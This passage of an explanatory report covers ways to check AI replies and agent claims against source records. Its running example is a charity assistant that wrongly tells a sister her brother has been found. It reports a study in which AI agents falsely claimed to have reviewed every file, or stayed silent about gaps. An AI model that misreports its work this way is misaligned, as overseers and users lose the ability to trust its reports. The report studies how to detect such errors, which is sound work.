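Smyth and colleagues measured how often agents exaggerate such coverage. They gave 12 models up to five tasks reviewing a collection of documents or computer code, all small enough for the model to read in full. Software then checked each run's tool results and counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file had reached the model.

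Even by this generous standard, the agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The combined share of incomplete runs with either problem ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Agents that falsely claimed to have completed the review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was unfinished.

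The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, so these rates do not predict how an assistant would describe a search of six registers. Their method of measuring coverage would transfer easily, though, because code can count the completed searches without asking the model how thorough it was.

### When the record is wrong or out of date

A receipt can show what the tool returned and when, but not that the register was right. In Basu's test, 98.7% of claims rated "Fully Verified", the highest category, were correct, and most of the errors came from wrong data in the tool's output. The test used simulated data, and a hospital register compiled during a flood could contain many more mistakes.

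A record's age is easier to check than its accuracy. The charity could decide that an admission entry more than 24 hours old can't support a claim about where the patient is now, and have code compare the entry's date with the current time. It should also repeat the search just before sending a delayed reply, since the hospital may have updated R-2207 in the meantime.

A second source can expose a wrong entry if it is independent of the first. An ambulance log that records a different hospital would be a good reason to call in a caseworker. But a regional database that copies St Anne's register every night will repeat the register's errors, so a match between the two is no better evidence than the register alone.

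Receipts also help after a mistake. If St Anne's corrects R-2207, the charity can find every reply based on the old entry and contact the families who received one. Without receipts linking replies to records, it would have to search its conversations by hand.

### Turning sentences into fields

Most of these checks begin by turning a sentence into fields. Sigloch and Benzmüller use text patterns for this, while Basu asks the model to list its own claims. Either way, the code cannot check a claim that this step misses. For example, "You can stop looking now" contains no name, date, count or record number for the code to compare.

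Code writes the sentence that states the verdict, so only the model's accompanying message needs this check. The validator could require every hospital, date, ward and number in that message to appear in R-2207 or in an approved list of contact details. This would stop the model from sending the sister to a ward that isn't in the register. It would still pass "I'm so glad we could bring you this good news", which a validator can catch only by assessing what the sentence means.

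## Checking a reply against source text

To catch a sentence such as "I'm so glad we could bring you this good news", a validator has to estimate what it means and whether the source text supports it. The source text may be a retrieved document, a tool result or a register entry.

### From a reply to a decision

A typical system works in six steps:

1. Split the reply into single claims.
2. Replace pronouns and other vague references, so that each claim makes sense on its own.
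3. Find the passages of source text most relevant to each claim.
4. Score how strongly each passage supports the claim.
5. Combine the scores.
6. Pass, block, change or escalate the reply.

In the invented case, the validator receives "We have found your brother. He is at St Anne's Hospital." A good splitter uses the sister's message to replace "your brother" and "he" with a name. This gives two claims, "The charity has found Daniel Osei" and "Daniel Osei is at St Anne's Hospital." The relevant passage, R-2207, establishes neither claim, so both should score low and the validator should block the reply.

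For high-stakes replies, a sensible way to combine the scores is:

$$\text{reply score} = \min_i \max_j s(c_i, p_j)$$

Here $s(c_i, p_j)$ is the estimated probability that passage $j$ supports claim $i$. The maximum selects the highest-scoring passage for each claim, and the minimum gives the reply the score of its weakest claim. An average could hide the error. If the assistant added four accurate details about the hospital, each scoring 0.95, the average would be 0.80 even with an identity claim scoring 0.20.

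The formula assumes a single passage can support a whole claim. If the register gives a patient's full name and a separate ward list gives his date of birth, neither passage alone identifies him, so the validator has to combine them before scoring the claim.

### How a splitter can lose the identity claim

A less careful splitter could let the same reply through:

| Sentence in the reply | What the splitter does | Result against R-2207 |
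|---|---|---|
| "We have found your brother." | Discards it as a friendly opening | Never checked |
| "He is at St Anne's Hospital." | Rewrites it as "D. Osei is at St Anne's Hospital." | Probably passes |

The rewritten claim closely resembles the register entry, so a checker could easily miss the difference between "admitted on 3 June" and "there now". The validator would then approve a statement about D. Osei that the sister would read as being about her brother.

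Both mistakes come from otherwise useful steps. Splitters discard some sentences because long answers contain examples and hypotheticals that no source could confirm. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a system which treats these passages as verifiable may penalise a model unfairly. Replacing pronouns is also necessary, but it can change a claim's meaning. *TriQua* (2026) tests whether split claims keep the meaning of the original and make sense alone. VeriScore, an established splitter, did best at making claims self-contained but was less faithful to the original text.

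Splitting too little causes a different error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a recurring mistake of treating a statement with several parts as one unit and accepting it when the evidence supported only some parts. A checker given the whole reply about Daniel might accept it because the surname and the hospital are right.

*The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses argumentation theory to explain the underlying problem, which is that evidence must justify a claim and not merely accompany it. The paper's method still splits the claim to find evidence, but then scores each passage again against the full claim. The charity could use the fragments to find R-2207, then check whether the entry supports "Daniel Osei, born 14 March 1985, is the patient at St Anne's."

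Manual reviews suggest that splitters rarely make serious errors on ordinary informational text. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, reports that reviewers found problems in 11 of 120 randomly chosen segments. These included five small shifts in meaning and two unresolved pronouns, but no omitted claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers examined 410 split claims. Only one misstated the original response, though another 13 could not be understood without their context.

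Even with no omissions in 120 segments, the true omission rate could be as high as about 2.5%. Encyclopaedic and veterinary answers also contain few sentences like "We have found your brother", where the same words serve as both a greeting and a factual claim. The charity's replies are short, so it can check each one whole as well as in pieces.

### Three kinds of checker

#### Entailment models

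An entailment model is a classifier that estimates whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. MiniCheck, from 2024, was an influential small model built to check generated claims against documents. Entailment models are usually far smaller than the models whose output they check, so an organisation can run one on its own computers.

An entailment model works well on an explicit claim paired with the right passage. It cannot recover a claim that the splitter dropped. It may also be of little use on a sentence like "You can stop looking now", which implies a fact without stating it.

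The third label, for claims the source leaves open, matters most for Daniel. R-2207 doesn't contradict the claim that he is the patient, so a validator that blocks only contradictions would let the claim through.

#### Token-level detectors

A token-level detector labels each word or part of a word in the reply as supported or unsupported. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, announced one called HaluGate in December 2025. In the project's example, a tool returns the Eiffel Tower's construction dates as 1887–1889 and its height as 330 metres, but the reply gives 1950 and 500 metres. The detector can mark just those two details, so a reviewer can see where the problem is.

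HaluGate combines three small models. The first determines whether the user's question needs factual checking. The second flags words that seem unsupported, and the third, an entailment model, compares each flagged phrase with the source. If the source supports the phrase, HaluGate removes the flag. Otherwise it labels the phrase as contradicted or unverifiable and rates contradictions as more severe. The charity would have to block a reply with either label.

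According to the project's own figures, the marking model alone reaches an F1 score of 59%. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of errors that the model flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The marking model missed nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags were wrong. The entailment stage can remove wrong flags, but it checks only the flagged phrases, so it cannot catch hallucinations that the marking model missed. vLLM reports no score for the full system.

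HaluGate's checks added 76 milliseconds to a typical reply and 162 milliseconds in the slowest 1% of cases, while vLLM estimates that a GPT-4 judge would take two to five seconds. HaluGate needs source text to compare with the reply, so if no tool has returned anything, it can only label a factual answer as unverified.

The Eiffel Tower reply contains wrong words, whereas every important word in the reply about Daniel has a counterpart in the input. "Brother" comes from the sister's message and "St Anne's Hospital" from the register. The error is in connecting the two, so a detector that labels each word separately may find nothing to mark.

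#### Model judges

A model judge can apply a rule written in ordinary language. The charity could ask it, "Would a relative who read this message think we had identified the missing person?" A capable judge should answer yes to "You can stop looking now" and to the sentence about good news. The software can then block any message that gets a yes unless the verdict field contains `identity_confirmed`.

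This narrow question is safer than asking whether the reply is accurate, because code has already determined who the patient is and the judge only needs to recognise what the message implies.

Judges are slower than small classifiers, may give different answers to the same input, and can be swayed by style. The judges that Advani tested on completed actions often took a confident closing message as evidence of success.

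### VerifAI and the checking of citations

*VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026) describes a biomedical search engine that checks its own citations. It searches about 25.5 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and gives the ten best results to a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model writes an answer with a PubMed number after each claim. An entailment model then compares each claim with the abstract it cites and labels the claim supported, contradicted or without evidence.

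The reader sees supported sentences in green, partly supported ones in orange, contradicted ones in red and those without a reference in grey. The reader then decides whether to trust each sentence, which is reasonable for a scientist who can open the abstract. But Daniel's sister cannot open the register, and an orange sentence saying that her brother is in hospital would still raise her hopes.

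The researchers fine-tuned the entailment model (trained it further) on scientific claims from the SciFact dataset. On 122 held-out examples, it scored an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.79 to 0.81 for three versions of GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. It had most trouble with contradicted claims, labelling four of the 27 as supported and two as having no evidence.

One of those claims was that metastases, tumours that have spread, have genetic changes very similar to those in the original tumour. The abstract described the two as developing along separate paths. Košprdić and colleagues attribute the mistake partly to vocabulary shared by the claim and the abstract. The names D. Osei and Daniel Osei present the same danger, because their wording overlaps heavily and only a small link between them is missing.

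The score fell sharply on HealthVer, a set of health claims from web searches about COVID-19. Even after the researchers added more SciFact examples to the training data, F1 reached only 0.48. The model correctly labelled 29% of the supported claims and 27% of the contradicted ones, and labelled most of the rest as having no evidence. A validator that blocked every claim the model didn't label as supported would have stopped many true statements. It would also have let errors through, since a third of the claims the model labelled as supported were not actually supported.

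In a test of the full system on 178 questions, the entailment model's labels matched reference labels from GPT-4 and GPT-4o 81% to 84% of the time. These figures measure agreement between models, so they do not show how often the labels were right.

Software can also repair citations. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes fact-checking articles and audits their references. The auditor deletes links to documents outside the supplied evidence. For each factual sentence without a citation, it then finds the three most similar passages and adds a reference if an entailment model scores one of them above 0.5. Finally, it removes surplus references from sentences that have several.

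In the competition's scoring, the cited evidence supported 34% of cited sentences, compared with 24% for the organisers' baseline system. Hasan and colleagues describe the auditor as editing references but never deleting false sentences. A sentence with one real but irrelevant citation could pass through unchanged, so the presence of a reference does not show that the sentence passed a check.

### Asking the model more than once

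Agreement across repeated samples is a different kind of evidence. The software has the model answer the same prompt several times, with some randomness in the wording of each reply, and compares the replies. If the model is inventing a detail, such as a ward number, it may invent a different one each time.

The comparison should ignore differences in wording. Semantic entropy, a measure that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups replies that mean the same thing, often by using an entailment model to test whether each implies the other. It then calculates how widely the replies spread across the groups:

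$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the replies, or of their probability, in group $k$. If ten replies divide evenly between "your brother is at St Anne's" and "we do not know whether this is him", the entropy is 0.69. If nine contain the first statement and one contains the second, it is 0.33. If all ten contain the first, it is zero, whether or not the statement is true.

The last case is a real possibility for Daniel. Every sample starts from the same prompt, which contains a hopeful question and an incomplete entry. If the model reports a match 98% of the time, all ten samples will agree about 82% of the time. More samples would give a better estimate of what the model tends to write, but would add no information about the patient.

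The double-answer check by Kalai and colleagues had the same limit. Blocking a reply when samples disagree is therefore useful, but their agreement is a poor reason to send it.

### What happens on a new dataset

A charity that buys a validator will probably see a score measured on somebody else's data. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested how well such scores carry over to other data. They compared simple statistical baselines, fine-tuned models, general language models and the two best systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition. The four datasets covered political and other claims from the web, biomedical claims written by experts, climate claims checked against Wikipedia, and climate posts from social media checked against scientific abstracts.

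The competition's runner-up, SANCTUARY, scored a macro-F1 of 0.70 on the biomedical claims, the best result in that test. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. On the social media posts, SANCTUARY fell to 0.31, slightly below the 0.33 from random guessing. A basic classifier that used only the words of the claim and no evidence scored 0.59.

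The classifier's success does not mean that evidence is unnecessary. It had trained on posts from the same dataset, and Usmanova and colleagues suspect that the posts' wording gave away some of the labels. Much of the other systems' difficulty arose because the posts used slang and hashtags and shared few words with the abstracts. A charity has a similar gap in wording between a warm message to a relative and an entry such as "male, about 40".

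#### Poor evidence and no evidence

To separate the search for evidence from the judgement about it, the researchers gave two Llama models passages that human annotators had selected. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points compared with automatically retrieved passages. They then tried three conditions with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, using the same prompt each time:

| Evidence supplied | Accuracy on web claims (63) | Accuracy on climate posts (55) |
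|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved by matching words | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Selected by annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Letting the model request a second search raised accuracy to 47.6% on the web claims but lowered it to 56.4% on the posts. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, even for a frontier model.

The 38.1% figure is hard to apply to a validator because the reference label records the verdict annotators reached with good evidence. If retrieval returned an irrelevant page and the model answered "not enough information", the scoring would count this as an error, even though it would be the right answer for a source check. The researchers found that language models often gave this answer too readily on some datasets, but they do not report how many of Claude's errors were of this kind.

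The 81.0% without evidence also suggests that a model can judge most public claims from memory, so it may appear to be checking sources when it is recalling facts. It cannot rely on recall for a patient admitted after its training ended.

The samples are small, and the labels are uncertain. Two Claude models reviewed 40 errors from across the datasets, and both classed 38% of them as labelling mistakes or debatable cases. Usmanova and colleagues therefore advise against giving much weight to differences of less than five points. The fall from 0.70 to 0.31 is far larger, so the charity should test any checker on its own replies and registers before relying on it.

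### Verdicts that survive without their evidence

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a verifier uses the evidence it cites. The verifier received a claim with a numbered list of sentences, gave a verdict and named the sentences that justified it. The researchers deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this four times. Once the evidence was gone, the verifier should have answered "not enough information".

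In one example, the claim was that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the researchers removed the sentence that established this, the verifier kept its verdict and cited an unrelated sentence.

The table gives results on FEVER, a large collection of claims checked against Wikipedia. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, show how much of its original accuracy each verifier kept when the evidence was removed. Lower is better, because a verifier should not reach the correct verdict without the evidence.

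| Verifier | Accuracy with all the evidence | Kept after one removal | Kept after four removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama, also trained on removed evidence | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced the model with the highest accuracy, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would choose it, but that model also depended least on evidence. Every training example included its evidence, so the model never had to abstain during training.

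The remedy was to train the model on each claim twice, once with its evidence and the correct verdict, and once without the evidence and with "not enough information" as the answer. The effect carried over to three other datasets, where the retrained model kept between 4% and 8% of its accuracy after the first removal. But on claims about climate, it was 74.9% accurate, compared with 84.5% for the ordinarily fine-tuned model. Some of the ordinarily fine-tuned model's extra accuracy may have come from verdicts based on memory.

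A judge can be right to keep its verdict after a sentence is removed, because another sentence in the list may support the same claim. This explains some of the results after one removal, but is a less likely explanation after four. The models are also small or old by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence of how today's leading judges would perform.

The charity could easily copy this test by taking cases in which hospital staff had confirmed an identity, deleting the confirmation from the evidence, and running the validator on what remains. If the validator still accepts "We have found your brother", it is relying on something other than the confirmation. The charity should also run the validator on the original cases, since one that rejects everything would pass the deletion test.

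### When the checker makes the same mistake

Using a second model to check the first helps most when the two make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges err together. They gave ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, pairs of replies whose better member was already known. The average correlation between the judges' errors, $\bar{\rho}$, was 0.206, where zero would mean no relationship. They converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

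$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.206} \approx 3.5$$

Ten votes therefore carried about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones. This number describes how uncertain the panel's average is, not how often its majority will be right.

Stronger judges made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

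#### Does a different model family help?

A common recommendation is to choose a judge from another developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some support for this. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they were more likely to pick the same wrong answer if they shared a developer or underlying architecture. Accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors.

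Hossain and colleagues found almost no benefit from choosing newer frontier judges from different developers. The average error correlation was 0.42 between developers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Pairing a frontier judge with a small open one reduced the correlation to 0.07. Adding five open judges to six frontier ones doubled the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8.

More independent panels did not always make better decisions. On the same dataset, the mixed panel of 11 chose correctly 91.5% of the time by majority vote, while the three frontier judges from different developers reached 93.3%. The weaker judges made different errors, but they also made more errors. These judges were choosing the better of two replies, so the correlations could differ when judges compare a claim with a record.

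#### Does a specialised checker help?

A small entailment model can be more accurate in its own field than a general model, as VerifAI's was on SciFact, but that doesn't show that the two models' errors are independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general judges with specialised decision models that grade work against written criteria. The two kinds made correlated errors, and the general judges repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, even when given instructions aimed at that model's known weaknesses.

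The study covered only two specialised models, and its data could not separate the possible causes, which include shared training data and disagreement among the human graders. If a reference grade is wrong, two accurate judges will both appear to err. The result still weakens the assumption that a specialised checker will catch what a general judge misses. To find out, the charity would have to run both on the same false confirmations and count how many neither catches.

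#### Judges and their own style

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that resembles its own output. Unlike shared error, it may lead a judge to rate a false sentence highly for its style even if the judge would reject the same claim in other words. vLLM lists self-preference among the faults of model judges but does not measure it. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge a related risk in their system, where one model plans, writes and criticises each article, so its criticism may repeat the reasoning it used when writing.

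The charity can test for self-preference with matched pairs. Staff would take 50 false confirmations that the assistant wrote and reword each one, keeping the claim the same. They would then give both versions to the judge with the same register entry. If the judge passes the assistant's wording more often than the staff's, style is affecting the verdict. Repeating the test with a judge from another model family would show whether switching judges reduces the difference.

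## Checking that two records or faces belong to the same person

A validator can determine from R-2207 that the entry does not identify Daniel, but not how likely it is that he is the patient. Statisticians use the term "record linkage" for deciding whether two records belong to the same person. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter gave this task a mathematical basis in their 1969 paper "A Theory for Record Linkage", and their method measures how much evidence each detail in R-2207 provides about whether the patient is Daniel.

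### How much each detail is worth

For each detail, the method compares two probabilities. The probability that the detail agrees when both records belong to the same person is $m$, and the probability that it agrees when they belong to different people is $u$. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{m}{u}$$

Each detail that agrees multiplies the odds of a match by its ratio.

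Suppose the hospitals in the flooded area hold 5,000 patient records, and one of them is Daniel's. Before any comparison, the odds that a particular record is his are about 1 to 5,000. Suppose also that one patient in 500 has the initial D and the surname Osei, half are male, and one in five is about 40. Daniel's record would almost certainly match on all three, so $m$ is close to 1 and the ratios are 500, 2 and 5.

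| Detail that agrees | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the record is Daniel's | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 5,000 | 0.02% |
| Initial and surname | 500 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Sex | 2 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| Approximate age | 5 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Date of birth (missing from R-2207) | 3,650 | 3,650 to 1 | 99.97% |

On average, one stranger among the 5,000 patients would fit the description as well as Daniel does. If the assistant wrote "We have found your brother" about every record like R-2207, it would be right half the time.

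A matching date of birth is such strong evidence because "about 40" covers roughly ten years, or 3,650 days, so a stranger of that age has a one in 3,650 chance of sharing Daniel's date of birth. Since R-2207 has no date, its ratio for that detail is 1 and the odds stay even. A conflicting date would lower them sharply. If clerks mistype 2% of dates, a conflict has a ratio of about 0.02, which leaves a 2% chance that the patient is Daniel. That chance is low but still justifies the charity's rule that a caseworker looks at conflicting records before anyone discards them.

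Fellegi and Sunter's method sorts pairs of records into matches, non-matches and possible matches, and a person reviews the possible matches. R-2207 is a possible match. The charity could use the odds to decide which hospital a caseworker phones first, but the odds are too rough to show the sister.

The even odds also assume that the charity has searched only a small part of the 5,000 records. If it searches them all and only R-2207 fits, the chance that R-2207 is Daniel's depends on whether the records include him under a recognisable name. A hospital may have admitted him as "unknown male", or not at all. When an average of one stranger's record fits by chance, it is as likely that none fits as that exactly one does. The chance that R-2207 is Daniel's therefore equals the chance that a hospital admitted him under a recognisable name. If the charity puts that at 70%, there is a 70% chance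 that the record is his.

### Relatives and common names

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the details are independent, meaning that a different person who shares one of them is no more likely than other people to share the next. Relatives break this assumption. A cousin called David Osei might share Daniel's surname, initial, sex and approximate age, and a flood could easily bring both men to the same hospital. A shared home address would normally be strong evidence of a match, but it cannot separate two brothers who live together. If Daniel had a twin called Dennis, even the full date of birth would not tell them apart.

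The ratio itself may also be wrong for common names. Osei is a common Ghanaian surname, so in a district with a large Ghanaian community, one patient in 50 might be a D. Osei, rather than one in 500. The odds for R-2207 would then be 1 to 10, and the reply would be wrong ten times out of eleven. A matching date of birth would still raise the probability to 99.7%.

A matching date of birth can also be weak evidence. If clerks enter 1 January whenever they don't know a birthday, and a tenth of the register has that date, a match on 1 January multiplies the odds that two records belong to the same person by at most about 10. The charity should count how often each name and date occurs in its own registers before it sets the ratios.

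### False candidates in a large search

A matcher that looks accurate when comparing one pair can make many mistakes when searching a large database. If its false match rate is 0.1%, it wrongly matches about one stranger in a thousand. A search of 50,000 records will then return about 50 strangers, so even if the right person's record is among the results, it is one of about 51 candidates.

In the invented example, the details in R-2207 are more specific, fitting only one stranger in 5,000. But a regional database of 50,000 patients would still contain about ten men who fit. Showing the sister only the highest-scoring candidate would hide the others, and that candidate could still be a stranger. The number of false matches also grows with each family that asks. Two hundred enquiries with 50 false candidates each would leave caseworkers with 10,000 wrong leads.

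Police searches of face databases have the same weakness, and some have led to wrongful arrests. Searching more records raises the chance of finding the right person, but it requires stronger evidence before anyone treats a candidate as a match.

### What language models add to sanctions screening

Banks must check customers and payments against lists of sanctioned people and organisations. Most use fuzzy matching, which measures how similar two strings of letters are. A language model may do better because it has learned which differences matter.

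In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Federal Reserve staff members Allen and Hatfield (2025) compared language models from four developers with several fuzzy matching methods. Averaged over a range of realistic thresholds, the larger models produced 92% fewer false matches than the best fuzzy method and detected 11% more true ones. Smaller models from the same developers cut false matches by 80% and detected as many true ones as the larger models.

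For example, one of their test names, "Mellat Insurance Company", refers to the same firm as "Mellat Ins. Co." but a different firm from "Mellot Insurance Corp." Counting changed letters puts the wrong firm closer, because abbreviating "Insurance" and "Company" changes more letters than replacing "a" with "o" and "Company" with "Corp." The language models recognised the abbreviations, and their scores separated close matches from near misses much better than the fuzzy scores did.

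The test data came from the U.S. Treasury's OFAC sanctions lists, which include the one that TransUnion matched against by name alone. Allen and Hatfield took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from ten countries. GPT-4o wrote plausible variations of each, some that should match the original and some that should not, and the researchers reviewed these variations in small batches. They left out individuals' names because many are phonetic transliterations, which the study did not cover.

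The study also compared one pair at a time, and half of the pairs were true matches. In a real search nearly every comparison is between strangers, so a 92% reduction could still leave many false candidates. The larger models also took 0.45 seconds per comparison on average, so 50,000 comparisons in sequence would take more than six hours. Allen and Hatfield used fuzzy matching for the obvious pairs and sent only the uncertain ones to a language model, which cut the time by 45% without losing accuracy.

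*OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for language models on a public collection of sanctions records, with F1 scores of up to 99.0%, compared with 91.3% for the rule-based matcher previously used in production. This evaluation, too, tested pairs of records rather than searches.

### Who should compare the dates?

A later study used records of people, and its results are less reassuring. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) created 12,200 imaginary bank customers from the British and EU sanctions lists. Of these, 1,200 represented people on the lists, often with a respelled name or a small error in the date of birth. The other 11,000 included people with the same name as a listed person but a different date of birth, and others with the same date of birth but a different surname.

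Fuzzy matching first raised alerts for customers who resembled a listed person. Three open language models then read each alert alongside a bank policy. The policy allowed them to dismiss an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was someone else, and small date errors and spelling variants did not count. For comparison, Huyut wrote a simple rule that dismissed an alert only when the dates conflicted.

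| Method | Listed people wrongly dismissed, of 1,097 | Innocent customers sent for investigation, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 0.6 |

The models cleared many innocent customers because they distinguished between similar surnames, which the date rule could not do. But each model also missed some listed people. DeepSeek mostly did so by treating small date errors as conflicts, although the policy prohibited this. Gemma often treated a typing error or a change in word order as a different name. In 17 of Qwen's 24 mistakes, its written assessment of the name and date supported an investigation, but it dismissed the alert anyway. A validator could catch that contradiction with a few lines of code.

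The table leaves out customers whom Huyut had built incorrectly. A fault in the program gave 21 listed people dates that really did conflict with the lists. Huyut had registered a safety test in advance that allowed the models to miss at most two percentage points more listed people than the rule. The models passed this test with the faulty customers included, but no model passed once they were removed. Huyut discovered the fault because the date rule had missed people it should always have caught.

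Huyut concludes that a rule should compare the dates of birth and that a model could help with the names, though the study did not test that combination. The models described the relationship between the dates correctly in about 98% of alerts, which is not accurate enough when ordinary code can compare dates perfectly. The code does need to allow for small errors. A rule that required identical dates missed 49% of the listed people, because half of them had a small error in their date of birth.

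The largest losses of true matches occurred in the initial search, before any model processed an alert. Fuzzy matching found every listed person whose name was unchanged but only 69% of those whose Arabic name had a Turkish spelling, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman". Adding an embedding-based search raised this to 74%. If the charity's search misses Daniel's record because his name is spelled differently, later checks can't recover it.

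### How a growing file lowers the standard for a match

A charity may spend weeks searching for a missing person and collect several records that it believes belong to that person. It may then ask a language model whether a new record belongs in the file. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* that models accept the same new record more readily as such a file grows.

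The study used companies that had won public contracts in France. The researchers used official company numbers, which the models never saw, to determine which records belonged together. They chose 266 legal entities with at least 17 records each. They showed a model 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 verified records of a company, followed by a new record, and asked whether the new record belonged to the same legal entity. The new record came either from that company or from another with a similar name.

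Six open models each answered for all 266 companies, and two Claude models answered for a random 100. The table shows how often each model wrongly accepted a similarly named company and how often it correctly accepted a true record.

| Model | Wrongly accepted, 1 record | Wrongly accepted, 16 records | Correctly accepted, 1 record | Correctly accepted, 16 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8% | 25.0% | 22.6% | 58.6% |
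| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.1% | 37.6% | 22.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5% | 36.8% | 18.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.4% | 33.8% | 42.5% | 81.2% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 4.1% | 17.7% | 14.3% | 44.4% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.4% | 24.1% | 2.6% | 62.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.5% | 24.5% | 11% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0% | 22.0% | 0% | 53% |

The false match rate rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points in the open models, by 24.0 points in Sonnet and by 22.0 in Haiku. The models also found many more true records, but most of the change came from accepting matches on weaker evidence. The AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, rose by only 0.05 to 0.08 in the open models. When Han and colleagues adjusted the threshold to keep false matches at the single-record level, only Qwen3-32B clearly found more true records with 16 records in the file than with one.

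Repeating the same record 16 times made five of the six open models slightly stricter, so length alone did not explain the effect. Han and colleagues suggest that each different record adds details that an unrelated company might share, such as a town or a word in the name, while the details that distinguish that company stay the same. Three models accepted companies that they had rejected when comparing the new record with each of the 16 records separately.

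#### One wrong record invites more

The researchers then replaced one of the verified records in the file with a record from a similarly named company and tested whether the model would accept another record from that company. Qwen2.5-32B accepted it 30.8% of the time when all four records in the file were verified, and 55.1% of the time when one of the four came from the other company. The acceptance rate rose for every open model. It also rose for the Claude models, though for Sonnet without written reasoning the increase could have been due to chance.

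If the charity wrongly adds R-2207 to Daniel's file, a later entry about the same stranger, such as a transfer to another hospital, will seem to confirm the match. The two entries agree because they both describe the stranger, not Daniel.

#### What helped

Telling the models to look for evidence of a different company did not remove the effect, and neither did showing them only four records. A threshold chosen from labelled examples worked better. In a simulation with 2,572 easily confused records that arrived one at a time, Han and colleagues chose the threshold that kept precision at the level of a matcher that saw only one record per company. Five of the six open models then found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true matches with no detectable loss of precision, although a loss of up to 10 points remained possible for some models. A single threshold for files of every size worked as well as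 separate ones, and rechecking old records added cost without improving the results.

The effect did not appear in a second dataset, of Czech and Bulgarian companies, where each record had a full address and one record was usually enough to identify the company. Showing 16 records changed the false match rate by between −9.3 and +2.0 points. Adding street addresses to the French records did not help, so the effect depended on how well one record identified a company rather than on the number of fields. In the Czech and Bulgarian data, wrongly adding another company's record still raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-32B accepted a second record from that company, from 2.4% to 67.5%.

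#### From companies to people

Han and colleagues did not test records of people, so their percentages may not apply to missing relatives. Unlike a company, which can have dozens of branches in different towns, a person has one date of birth. A record with Daniel's full name and date of birth resembles the Czech and Bulgarian data, where more records made little difference.

Like the French data, R-2207 is weak evidence on its own. If Daniel's file already contained a shelter entry for "Dan Osei", a bus ticket from another town and a sighting near St Anne's, a model would have more details to connect with almost any D. Osei. The charity should compare each new record, one at a time, with the sister's original description and with hospital-confirmed records. It should keep possible matches in a separate list that the model does not see when judging the next record.

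### What a matcher's confidence is worth

Some matchers report a probability with each answer, which is useful only if it is well calibrated. Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) tested calibration in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*. They trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model far smaller than those in today's chatbots, to match products, academic citations, songs and companies.

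They measured calibration by sorting the predictions into groups with similar stated probabilities. For each group $b$, they compared the average stated probability $c_b$ with the share of pairs that really matched, $a_b$. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions $n_b$ in each group out of $N$ in total:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|c_b - a_b|$$

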